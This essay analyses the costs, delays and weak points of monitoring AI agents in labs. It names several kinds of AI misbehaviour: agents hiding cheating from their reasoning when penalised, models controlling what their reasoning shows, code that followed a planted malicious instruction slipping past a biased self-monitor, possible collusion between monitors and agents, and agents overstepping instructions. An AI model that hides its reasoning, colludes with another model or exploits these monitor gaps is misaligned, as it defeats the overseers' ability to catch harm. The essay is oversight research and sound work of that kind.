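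In one coding test, a model that rated its own code in a new conversation scored a randomly chosen working piece above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when it rated the code one turn after writing it, and to 89% when it rated the code in the same response. In another test, this bias toward its own code made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably help.

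A lab can remove much of this bias by giving the review to a fresh copy of the model. The copy has to process the transcript again, but the extra computing is probably worth it. Tests can also miss the bias, because it was strongest when models judged actions they had just generated and much weaker on fixed examples from elsewhere. A lab that tests a self-reviewing agent on a standard set of other models' mistakes may therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work.

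A fresh copy still has the same training, so the next step would be to use another company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

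Using models from different developers reduced shared errors only a little. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the smaller leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the larger one. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so the models good enough to monitor a frontier agent are the most likely to share its mistakes.

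These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because some of the answers counted as errors were correct. Kim and colleagues used exam questions from the same family as those in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which examined 160 questions that all of its 37 models had answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six more. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test.

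Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another, and the results help explain why a weak checker takes up staff time. Every grader overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones, because a grader approves a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake and rejects a right answer when it lacks knowledge the other model has. A weak monitor checking a frontier agent's work is likewise grading a stronger model, so some of its false alarms will concern good work that it was not capable enough to assess. Those alarms are likely to be the hardest for staff to clear.

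Other studies, of tasks closer to a checker's job, also give little support for choosing a checker by its developer. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, asked 24 monitors from nine model families to find deliberately sabotaged code. When the monitors were equally skilled, mixing families did not measurably improve detection, and the skill of the individual monitor mattered far more. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that an auditor from a different family would share fewer errors with the model it was checking, and found that it did not. Among the pairs of different models compared, the two with the most similar errors came from different developers.

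In that fact-checking study, the second stage helped most when its errors differed most from those of the judge it replaced. The arrangement with an error overlap of 0.34 gained 10.0 points, while the one with an overlap of 0.65 gained 3.0. The study compared only six arrangements and presents the pattern as an observation rather than a law. Still, it suggests that a lab should measure how much a checker's errors overlap with its agent's, rather than assume that two models are independent because they have different names.

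Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, proposed a cheap way to do this kind of screening. Their method asks how much better a standard compression program does on two models' answers together than on each separately. If *C* is the compressed length of a text, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

distance = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

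Two answers that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou corrected for differences in how often each character appears, then compared 38 models on 100 open-ended prompts. They used the distances to predict which pairs of models would make the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. A more familiar measure, how far the answers differed in meaning, was almost no help in predicting shared mistakes.

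Diversity helps, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The relationship was also fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after accounting for ability and meaning. A lab could use the method to shortlist checkers, but it would still need to test them on its own agents' mistakes.

The better reason to pay for a checker from another developer is that models from the same lab might share *aims*, which none of these studies tested. A rival's model may misread the same line of code as the agent but still have no reason to protect the agent. Anthropic checked whether its own models would cover for one another. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, many chosen at random or by keyword search, and found no sign that the monitoring models had deliberately tampered with scores. Anthropic also ran a small number of tests in which a monitor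 might have been tempted to overlook another copy's behaviour, and saw nothing worrying. It acknowledges that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that it relied largely on Opus 4.6 to grade them.

A monitor from another company also needs to see the agent's work, which labs guard closely. In METR's study, OpenAI asked that only its own models read the GPT-5 transcripts that included raw reasoning. A lab with the same policy could still show a rival's model the agent's actions, but without the raw reasoning that monitor would have less evidence than one of the lab's own.

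### Ten bad sessions in a hundred thousand

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real discoveries. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 agent sessions and 10 of them contain something staff would want to stop. The rates below are invented, but 1% is close to the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's fuller monitor flagged in April, and 5% is the threshold METR used.

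| | Newest model as monitor | Older model as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions it flags | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Share of acceptable sessions it flags | 1% | 5% |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 5,000 |
| Sessions staff must read | 1,009 | 5,006 |
| Sessions read for each bad one found | 112 | 834 |
| Staff time at 15 minutes a session | 252 hours | 1,252 hours |

The older monitor finds a third fewer bad sessions and takes five times as much staff time. If *p* is the share of sessions that are bad, *d* the share of those that the monitor detects and *f* its false-alarm rate, staff must read

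1 + *f*(1 − *p*) / (*dp*)

sessions for each bad one they find. When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f* divided by *d*. Raising detection from 60% to 90% would cut the reading by a third, whereas lowering false alarms from 5% to 1% would cut it by four fifths.

At $100 an hour, the older monitor adds about $100,000 in staff time, or $1 per session. To be cheaper overall, it would have to save more than that in computing, even if the lab put no value on the three extra bad sessions that the newest model finds. It is unlikely to save that much on a short coding session. But if a session runs for hours, a frontier model might well use more than $1 of computing to read the transcript, and the older monitor could then be cheaper.

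A lab would filter these alarms before staff read any. In April, Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work) a week, after a further automated stage had discarded 95% of the flags. Anthropic tested that stage by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four got through. If the same stage removed 95% of the false alarms in the example and passed on 80% of the real cases, staff would read 57 sessions with the newest monitor and find about seven bad ones. With the older monitor, they would read 255 and find about five. The filter makes the workload manageable with either monitor, but the older one still requires more than four times as much reading. Five transcripts are too few to establish a pass rate of 80%.

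A more capable monitor can raise more alarms. When Anthropic let its fuller monitor reason before giving a verdict, detection in the 69 side-objective runs rose from 70% to 93%, but the share of ordinary traffic it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%. Some of the extra flags may have been deserved, but the later stages had over three times as many to handle, and the monitor used more computing power.

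In the same example, running the older monitor alongside the newest one, as OpenAI does with some of its monitors, is a very inefficient way to catch honest mistakes. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the older model has a 60% chance of catching the one bad session that the newest model missed, but it adds about 4,950 new false alarms. Staff would read about 8,250 sessions for each extra bad one found. If the models share many blind spots, so that the older one catches only a fifth of what the newest misses, staff would read nearly 25,000.

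The older monitor is much more attractive as insurance. If the newest model shared the agent's aims and reported none of the ten bad sessions, the older one would still catch six. A lab that could afford only one monitor and cared only about how many bad sessions it caught should choose the older one if it thought the chance of such collusion was greater than one in three. At one in three, the newest model's expected catch falls from nine to six. Hardly anyone would put the chance that high for today's models, which supports using the newest model as the main monitor. A much smaller chance could still justify running the older one as well, because the loss would be so large if the newest model reported nothing.

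The lab can reduce the cost of an independent monitor by giving it a stricter threshold or by using it only where an agent could do serious damage.

### Are older models cheaper to run?

An older OpenAI model can cost more to run than a newer one. The GPT-5 series has been among the cheapest per token that the company has made, while GPT-4, which is much weaker, costs more. Newer models often need less computing for each token. A lab that chose GPT-4 as a monitor for its independence could therefore pay more for each token it read, in addition to the cost of clearing its false alarms.

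A small version of a new model is usually cheaper, but developers often train it on a larger model's outputs. It might then pick up the larger model's faults, including those the lab wanted an independent checker to catch. The lab could therefore end up with a checker that is both weaker than the agent and closely related to it.

The price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens each model uses. A newer monitor that writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict can cost more per session than an older one that answers immediately, even at a lower price per token. The lab can turn the reasoning off, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the monitor would then miss more. A useful comparison therefore includes the cost of computing for reading and reasoning, any repeated calls for long transcripts, and the staff time that follows a verdict.

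### Paying for reasoning that monitors can read

A lab can also make an agent easier to monitor, so that a weaker checker is good enough. In METR's tests, monitors caught GPT-5 completing a side task 52% of the time when they saw only its outputs and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. (METR first published a much larger gap and corrected it in July.) For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning. The comparison is rough because the runs with visible reasoning covered only some of the tasks.

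With the GPT-5 figures and METR's 5% false-alarm rate, staff at the lab with ten bad sessions would read about 5,000 sessions whether or not the reasoning was visible. They would find eight of the bad sessions with the reasoning visible and about five without it. Making the reasoning visible would therefore cut the reading for each bad session found from 962 sessions to 626, without improving the monitor.

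OpenAI has used the term "monitorability tax" for two different drawbacks of keeping an agent's reasoning readable. The earlier one appears in *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025. When the company penalised an agent in training for reasoning that revealed cheating, the agent at first became more capable and better behaved. When the penalty was too strong, the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. A lab may therefore have to forgo such penalties and the improvement they would have brought. This leaves it with a somewhat worse agent but adds nothing to its computing bill.

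In its later meaning, the tax is the extra inference a lab may need when it uses a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a large model that reasons briefly. The two often perform similarly, and the longer reasoning gives a monitor more to work with, but it can take more computing in total. The smaller model should also be less able to hide something from a monitor. OpenAI found that larger models were somewhat better at deliberately controlling what they write in their reasoning, though the effect tapered off, and that this control fell quickly as models reasoned for longer.

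Suppose the smaller model needs half as much computing per token but writes three times as many tokens. A job that took the large model 100 units of computing now takes 150, or 50% more. The monitor also has three times as much text to process. If monitoring used 20 units before, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 20%, and grew in proportion to the text, it would now use 60. The total would rise from 120 units to 210, an increase of 75%.

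These numbers are invented, and the actual increase in computing could be much smaller where the smaller model needs only a little more reasoning. A lab could also limit the extra computing to checks on agents with access to training code or sensitive clusters, where a missed problem would do the most damage. If it covered every agent, the lab would spend extra computing on all 100,000 sessions to make ten of them easier to catch.

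## How long does research wait for a monitor or a human reviewer?

In March 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents offline. The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended, graded anything suspicious by severity and alerted staff, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). It reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months without delaying any of them.

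The drawback is that the result comes late, because the half-hour began only when a session finished, and sessions can be long. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of a software team at OpenAI, describes single Codex runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers were asleep. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of such a run, staff might not hear of it until six and a half hours later.

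*Bistable by Construction* (2026) timed a small, fast model as it debugged open-source software and found a median gap of 1.53 seconds between actions. At that pace, an agent could take nearly 1,200 more actions before a 30-minute deadline passed. Larger models think longer between actions, so they would take fewer.

Delay matters more when the lab can't undo the damage. Engineers can revert a bad code change, and Anthropic could discard three days of Mythos Preview's training, but nobody can recall data that has left the company. Anthropic's April risk update calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions and relies on security measures and blocking checks instead. At the time, though, Anthropic had not tested its sandboxes or blocking classifiers for internal agents against the dangers the update assessed.

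### Half a minute per action

A blocking check adds its own running time to every action it covers. If an agent takes *T* seconds per action, a check takes *L* seconds, and a share *q* of actions has to wait for one, the work takes

1 + *qL*/*T*

times as long as it would without checks. The reasoning monitor that Fayyazi and colleagues tested took 33 seconds per call, and their fastest agent took 5.8 seconds per turn. If every action waits, each one takes 38.8 seconds instead of 5.8, and the work is about 6.7 times slower. A one-hour task would take six hours and 41 minutes. If only 2% of actions wait, the average delay is 0.66 seconds per action, and the same task takes about 11% longer, or an hour and seven minutes.

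The table applies the same 33-second check to agents of different speeds. The first row uses the debugging agent from *Bistable by Construction*, and the others use the three agent speeds from Fayyazi and colleagues.

| Agent's time per action | Time taken if every action waits | Time taken if 2% of actions wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.53 seconds | 22.6 times as long | 43% longer |
| 5.8 seconds | 6.7 times as long | 11% longer |
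| 8.8 seconds | 4.8 times as long | 8% longer |
| 30 seconds | 2.1 times as long | 2% longer |

A check that takes a fixed amount of time slows a fast agent proportionally more than a slow one. If a lab speeds up its agents but not its monitor, waiting takes up a larger share of the total time.

These figures apply when the agent's actions are quick, such as reading a file. A training experiment can run for hours, and a 33-second check before a six-hour experiment adds only 0.15% to the time. Slow, careful checks therefore add little delay if a lab reserves them for launching runs, merging code and deleting data. Applying the same check to every file an agent opens would take far more time.

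Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a blocking check that is fast enough for ordinary commands. In its "auto mode", a classifier decides whether each command may run, instead of the user. The first stage outputs a single-token verdict and has a deliberately low threshold for flagging commands. It wrongly flags about 8.5% of real traffic, according to Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged commands. In a test on 10,000 real internal requests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%, according to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*

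If the second stage took five seconds, sending it 8.5% of actions would add about 7% to the running time of an agent with 5.8-second turns. If the 33-second monitor were the second stage, it would add 48%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns users only that tool calls may be slightly affected in speed, so the real second stage is presumably much quicker than 33 seconds. The pipeline also let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

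### When other work fills the wait

An agent waiting for a check does not need chips to generate text, so the lab can use them for another agent. If blocking checks made every task take 6.7 times as long, the lab could still complete as many tasks per day by keeping about seven agents in progress for each one it had before.

Each task still takes 6.7 times as long, which matters when the next task depends on it. For example, four two-hour experiments, each followed by a half-hour review, take two and a half hours in total if they are independent and run at the same time, with four reviewers free. If each experiment builds on the reviewed result of the last, the sequence takes ten hours, compared with eight without review, and extra agents do not shorten it.

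A shortage of reviewers causes a delay even when experiments are independent. The four experiments finish together after two hours, but if one person reviews them all, the last approval comes four hours after the start. Starting more agents in response only lengthens the reviewer's queue.

Running tasks in parallel also helps less when tasks hold on to their chips while they wait. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds of attempts at once, and some training systems wait for all of them, including the one with the slowest check, before they update the model. One in ten calls to Fayyazi and colleagues' monitor took 55 seconds or more. If 100 attempts each waited for one call to this monitor, at least one call would almost certainly take that long, so the whole batch would usually wait at least 55 seconds. Pausing an entire large training run is worse still, because the chips assigned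 to it may sit idle.

### What a false alarm holds up

Since serious misbehaviour is rare, false alarms cause most of the time that agents spend waiting for a person. If a share *f* of acceptable actions sets off an alarm, and a person takes *H* seconds to clear each one, the average delay is *f* × *H* per action. With auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a person who answers in five minutes, the average delay would be 1.2 seconds, which adds 21% to a 5.8-second turn. If every false alarm from the first stage went straight to the same person, the average delay would be 25.5 seconds, and the work would take more than five times as long.

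A single false alarm can delay a long run by much more than the average. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 actions has a 55% chance of setting off at least one. If that happens at eleven at night and the run needs a person to continue, it may sit idle until morning. Auto mode mostly avoids this because the agent can try something else after a refusal, and the system asks the user only if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. A false alarm then delays the agent by perhaps a turn or two.

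In August, OpenAI chose a rule that lets training and evaluation continue while staff investigate. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same two limits.

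Under this rule, an alarm that staff clear in 25 minutes uses their time but does not delay the run, while one that takes three hours to clear stops the run for two and a half. The false alarms that delay research are therefore the ones that are hard to interpret, and a weak monitor would probably raise more of them.

Suppose a training run sets off four critical false alarms a week, staff fail to clear one of them in time, and the resulting pause lasts six hours. The run loses 3.6% of the week. If the monitor raised twice as many false alarms and staff cleared the same share in time, the run would lose 7.1%. The actual loss would probably be greater, because the same staff would have twice as many alarms to investigate and would miss the deadline more often.

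Letting work continue means that real misbehaviour can also continue for up to an hour after the monitor flags it. In that time, an agent with 5.8-second turns could take about 620 actions. The rule suits problems that develop over hours or that a sandbox contains in the meantime, but a single destructive command needs to be checked before it runs.

OpenAI's earlier experience with coding agents suggests the most serious alarms can be very rare. In the five months to March, no real session reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. *How we monitor internal coding agents* says the more severe cases went to human review within 30 minutes. The August system also covers cybersecurity evaluations, which are likely to set off more alarms.

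### How Anthropic's reviewers fell behind

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat, and it has been building tools to catch cheating in training since then. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every training environment before and during training runs. The automated review could keep growing, but a person had to judge each environment it flagged.

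By spring 2026, faults were appearing in new environments faster than staff could filter out or fix them. Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff traced the accident to several misconfigurations and found other faults along the way in code that had become messy.

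In April, Anthropic began a month-long freeze on changes to its production environments, which it used to rebuild the underlying software and the review process. Environments now had to follow an agreed specification. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of them, and these had to be fixed and certified again before they could re-enter training.

A simple model of a queue shows how a review team can get into this position quite suddenly. If flags arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per day, and reviewers can clear an average of *c* per day, the average time from flag to ruling is

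1 / (*c* − *a*) days.

Take a team that can clear ten flags a day. The formula assumes that the time each ruling takes also varies at random.

| Flags arriving per day | Average time to a ruling |
|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

Increasing the number of flags from 8 a day to 9.9, a rise of less than a quarter, makes the wait twenty times as long. If reviewers are already busy, a modest rise in the false-alarm rate can delay research for days. To shorten the wait, the lab can hire more reviewers or make the monitor more precise. It can also stop new work from arriving, as Anthropic's freeze did by halting changes to the environments.

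Reviewers can also shorten the queue by taking less care. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags. Haste may have contributed, although the company did not say so, and some of the flags may have been hard to judge. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which will probably make each ruling slower. It therefore also needs the other part of its plan, working with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise.

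Manual review held up training again in August. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them.

### Fifty sessions a week

People read very little of the record of the agents that Anthropic's own staff use. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's researchers reviewed about 50 trajectories a week by hand in August, the same number as in April. At 15 minutes each, that takes 12.5 hours, about a third of one person's working week. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, so the two companies sent human reviewers similar numbers of cases.

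This review delays research very little, because people read few trajectories and read them after the fact. Its weakness is that most of the agents' work is never seen by a person. Anthropic's system summarises what the monitors flagged and picks out the most concerning cases for a researcher. If agent use grows fivefold and people still read 50 trajectories a week, the share they read will fall by four fifths, and Anthropic will depend more heavily on the automated stages to choose the right 50.

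People cannot realistically read everything that a monitor flags at this scale. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for past incidents. At 15 minutes each, people would have needed 2.3 million hours to read them, which is a year's work for about 1,150 people.

### Code waits longer and gets fewer comments

Research most often waits for a person at code review. According to Anthropic's April update, people reviewed all code before it entered the company's shared codebases, which held most of the important code used directly to develop models but only some of the research code.

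Engineers have more code to review because agents are writing more of it. If an engineer spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, and everyone now merges eight times as much, reviewing it at the same speed would take 40 hours a week. That would leave no time for other work, so either the wait grows or each line gets less attention.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes review as a bottleneck after code output per engineer tripled in a year. The company responded with a team of agents that examines nearly every proposed change. An average review takes around 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, and the share of changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though a busy engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it. A person still gives final approval, so the agents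 add around 20 minutes before a decision that may take hours.

Automated comments do not necessarily speed up review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI reviewers could reduce manual effort but sometimes produced more comments without shortening the time to review.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, measured how human reviewers change as they see more AI-written code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to public software projects, 11,429 reviews in total over seven months of 2025, and compared the earlier and later parts of each person's record.

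| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from proposal to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |

Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their records than in the first. Most of the 13.5 hours was probably spent in a queue, since reviewers who wrote less were unlikely to be reading for three times as long.

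A delay of this size would slow a research loop considerably. If an agent needs an hour to write a change and cannot begin the next until someone approves it, a 3.9-hour wait allows about five changes in 24 hours, and a 13.5-hour wait allows fewer than two. Reviewers inside a lab are probably quicker than maintainers of public projects, many of whom are volunteers, but a growing queue would lengthen the wait in a lab too.

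It is harder to tell whether the reviewers became careless. Yu and colleagues think habit and workload explain the pattern better than justified trust does. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, and AI-written changes did not become smaller. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But the agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality, so they could not rule out that the code had improved.

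*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked at open-source AI projects, which are closer to the labs' own work. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. They reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that run fleets of agents. Reviewers also left fewer comments per line as the volume of code grew.

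Some staff at the labs describe the same shift. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

### A team that stopped waiting

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI dealt with the bottleneck by making human review optional. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had Codex write every line of an internal software product. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, and three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

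As the agents produced more, the team ran short of people to test the results. It gave the agents ways to run and inspect the product themselves, and moved almost all code review to other agents. It kept very few checks that could block a merge. When a test failed unpredictably, the team often reran it later instead of holding up the change. "Corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," Lopopolo writes, adding that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced code slowly.

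The team spent some of the saved time cleaning up poor code that the agents had written. For a while, this took every Friday, a fifth of the team's week. The team later had agents look for such code on a regular schedule and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

The policy makes sense where mistakes are easy to see and reverse, as they often are in internal software products. It works much less well for the code and environments that train a model, because a flaw there may show up only in the finished model's behaviour, and fixing it can mean repeating part of the training.

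### The fiftieth request

When a person approves an agent's commands one by one, the agent has to wait for each approval, and the check is usually a poor one. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a dangerous command appeared partway through a coding session as a routine permission request. Hyrax.dev reports that the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate did not change.

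Paid testers may take less care than engineers protecting their own company's systems, so catch rates inside a lab could be higher. But ordinary users don't seem to read permission requests closely either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. If auto mode caused the whole difference, permission requests were reducing the other customers' output by a fifth. Some of the difference may instead reflect which teams chose to switch.

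Too many approval requests can also lead people to remove the check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who tired of approving commands before auto mode existed could either set up a sandbox, which took effort to maintain, or turn off permission requests entirely, which was unsafe.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe because the reviewer becomes fatigued. It compares a guard that refers five actions a day with one that refers 500. The person reviewing 500 is likely to be approving by habit when the dangerous action comes up.

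The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough comparison. If a filter sends a human reviewer only four fifths of dangerous commands, but keeps requests few enough that the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous commands they see, the two together stop about 14% of all dangerous commands. If the reviewer sees every command and catches only 5% of the dangerous ones, the agent also waits far more often. Neither rate is high enough to rely on, but using the filter is nearly three times as effective and involves less waiting.

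Reviewers can work hard and still miss a fault, so fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A lab therefore can't decide which reviews need more time by asking reviewers how sure they are.

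Better tools may help reviewers work faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A lab with a long review queue would still benefit from the same accuracy in less time, as long as nobody took the extra confidence as evidence that the work was sound.

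*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the agents too much and stop forming their own understanding of the task, and over time they can lose the skills needed to check it. This can go unnoticed for a long time, until there is a visible failure.

People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. According to hyrax.dev, Claude Code users who approve 97% of individual requests reject 39% of the agent's plans. The difference may partly reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. But a user also reads a plan only once, before the agent starts, whereas approving each step might mean dozens of interruptions.

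Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar way to concentrate human attention after the work is done. Independent auditors would select a piece of research and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. A team that could not do so would have to stop developing the work, and any release that depended on it, until it had fixed the problem. If auditors selected one contribution in 50 and each audit took a team's whole eight-hour day, the average delay would be about ten minutes per contribution, though teams that failed would wait much longer.

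## How much slower does the whole research programme become?

The same check slows a fast lab more than a slow one. Suppose a research project takes a team 100 working days by hand. Agents take over 90 days' worth of the work and do it ten times as fast, so that part takes nine days. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project takes 19 days and the lab works 5.3 times as fast as before. If people also spend five days checking the agents' work, and the project pauses while they do, it takes 24 days. The speed-up falls to 4.2 times, so the lab is 21% slower than it would be without the checks.

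In general, if agents do a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, and human checks take a share *h* of the original time, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*k* + *h*]

If agents instead take over 99 of the 100 days of work and do them 100 times as fast, the project takes about two days without checks, one of human work and one of agent work. That is a speed-up of 50. With the same five days of checks, the project takes seven days and the speed-up falls to 14. The loss is 72%, even though people check as quickly as before, because checking now takes up most of the project instead of about a fifth.

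| Share of work agents do | How much faster they do it | Speed-up without checks | Speed-up with five days of checks | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 times | 1.7 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 | 4.2 | 21% |
| 95% | 30 times | 12 | 7.6 | 38% |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 | 14 | 72% |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

If checks take five of every 100 days and agents can't shorten them, no agent can make the lab more than 20 times as fast. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967. According to AI Engineer's *AI cost and performance engineering*, he argued that the parts of a computation that don't speed up limit the benefit of faster arithmetic.

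The share of speed lost equals *h* multiplied by the speed-up the lab has with its checks in place. A lab that works twice as fast as it used to, roughly where Anthropic is now, would lose 10% of its possible speed to five days of checks. Five days is an invented figure, because no lab has said how much time its checks take.

The other two numbers have some basis. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, and a person would normally have needed two or three days, so a *k* of ten is realistic for some tasks. The share *a* is harder to estimate. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request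 while a person supervises and approves the result. If only the work Claude leads counts, *a* is far below 0.9. That would help explain why whole labs have sped up much less than the tasks that sped up most. OpenAI likewise warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures for agent use and experiments.

### Will checking still take five days?

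A lab whose agents improve from the second row of the table to the fourth would have to cut the checks from five days per project to about half a day to keep the loss at 21%. Whether a lab could do this depends on what people have to look at.

The time spent on checks will grow instead if people have to read everything the agents write. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents working around the clock would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading full-time would get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly a ten-thousandth of that. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's supply of AI chips has recently grown, the share that researchers could read would fall to about a millionth in four years. Much of the text would be repetitive reasoning that nobody needs to read. Still, for human checks to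 stay at five days per 100, automated monitors would have to condense the record by a factor of thousands before anyone read it.

Sampling scales much better. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which a team has to explain its work without help from AI, to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If 25% of a lab's research contributions would fail such an audit, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the lab would need 90 audits. These numbers are almost the same whether the lab produces 500 contributions in a quarter or 50,000, so *h* falls as output grows. Like sampled monitoring, these audits would probably miss a single act of sabotage, so they can replace only some of the other checks.

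A lab can also reassign its staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of them only by people, and assumes that the lab assigns staff wherever they add most to research output. When agents take over 90% of the work, the people who used to do it can help with the remaining 10% and with the checks. If twice as many people share those jobs, and the work divides evenly, checks reduce the lab's speed by 15% instead of 21% in the first example, and by 63% instead of 72% in the second.

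In that model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves. But if a rule requires a person to check the work, that task will not shrink, however capable the agents become, unless the lab decides to relax the rule.

### The chips that monitors use

The formula leaves out computing power, which monitors take from research even when nobody waits for them. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the square root of computing power (an exponent of 0.5). A lab that diverts 6% of its chips to monitoring, as in the earlier example, then progresses 0.94^0.5 ≈ 0.97 times as fast, a loss of about 3%. For small diversions, the loss is roughly the exponent multiplied by the share diverted.

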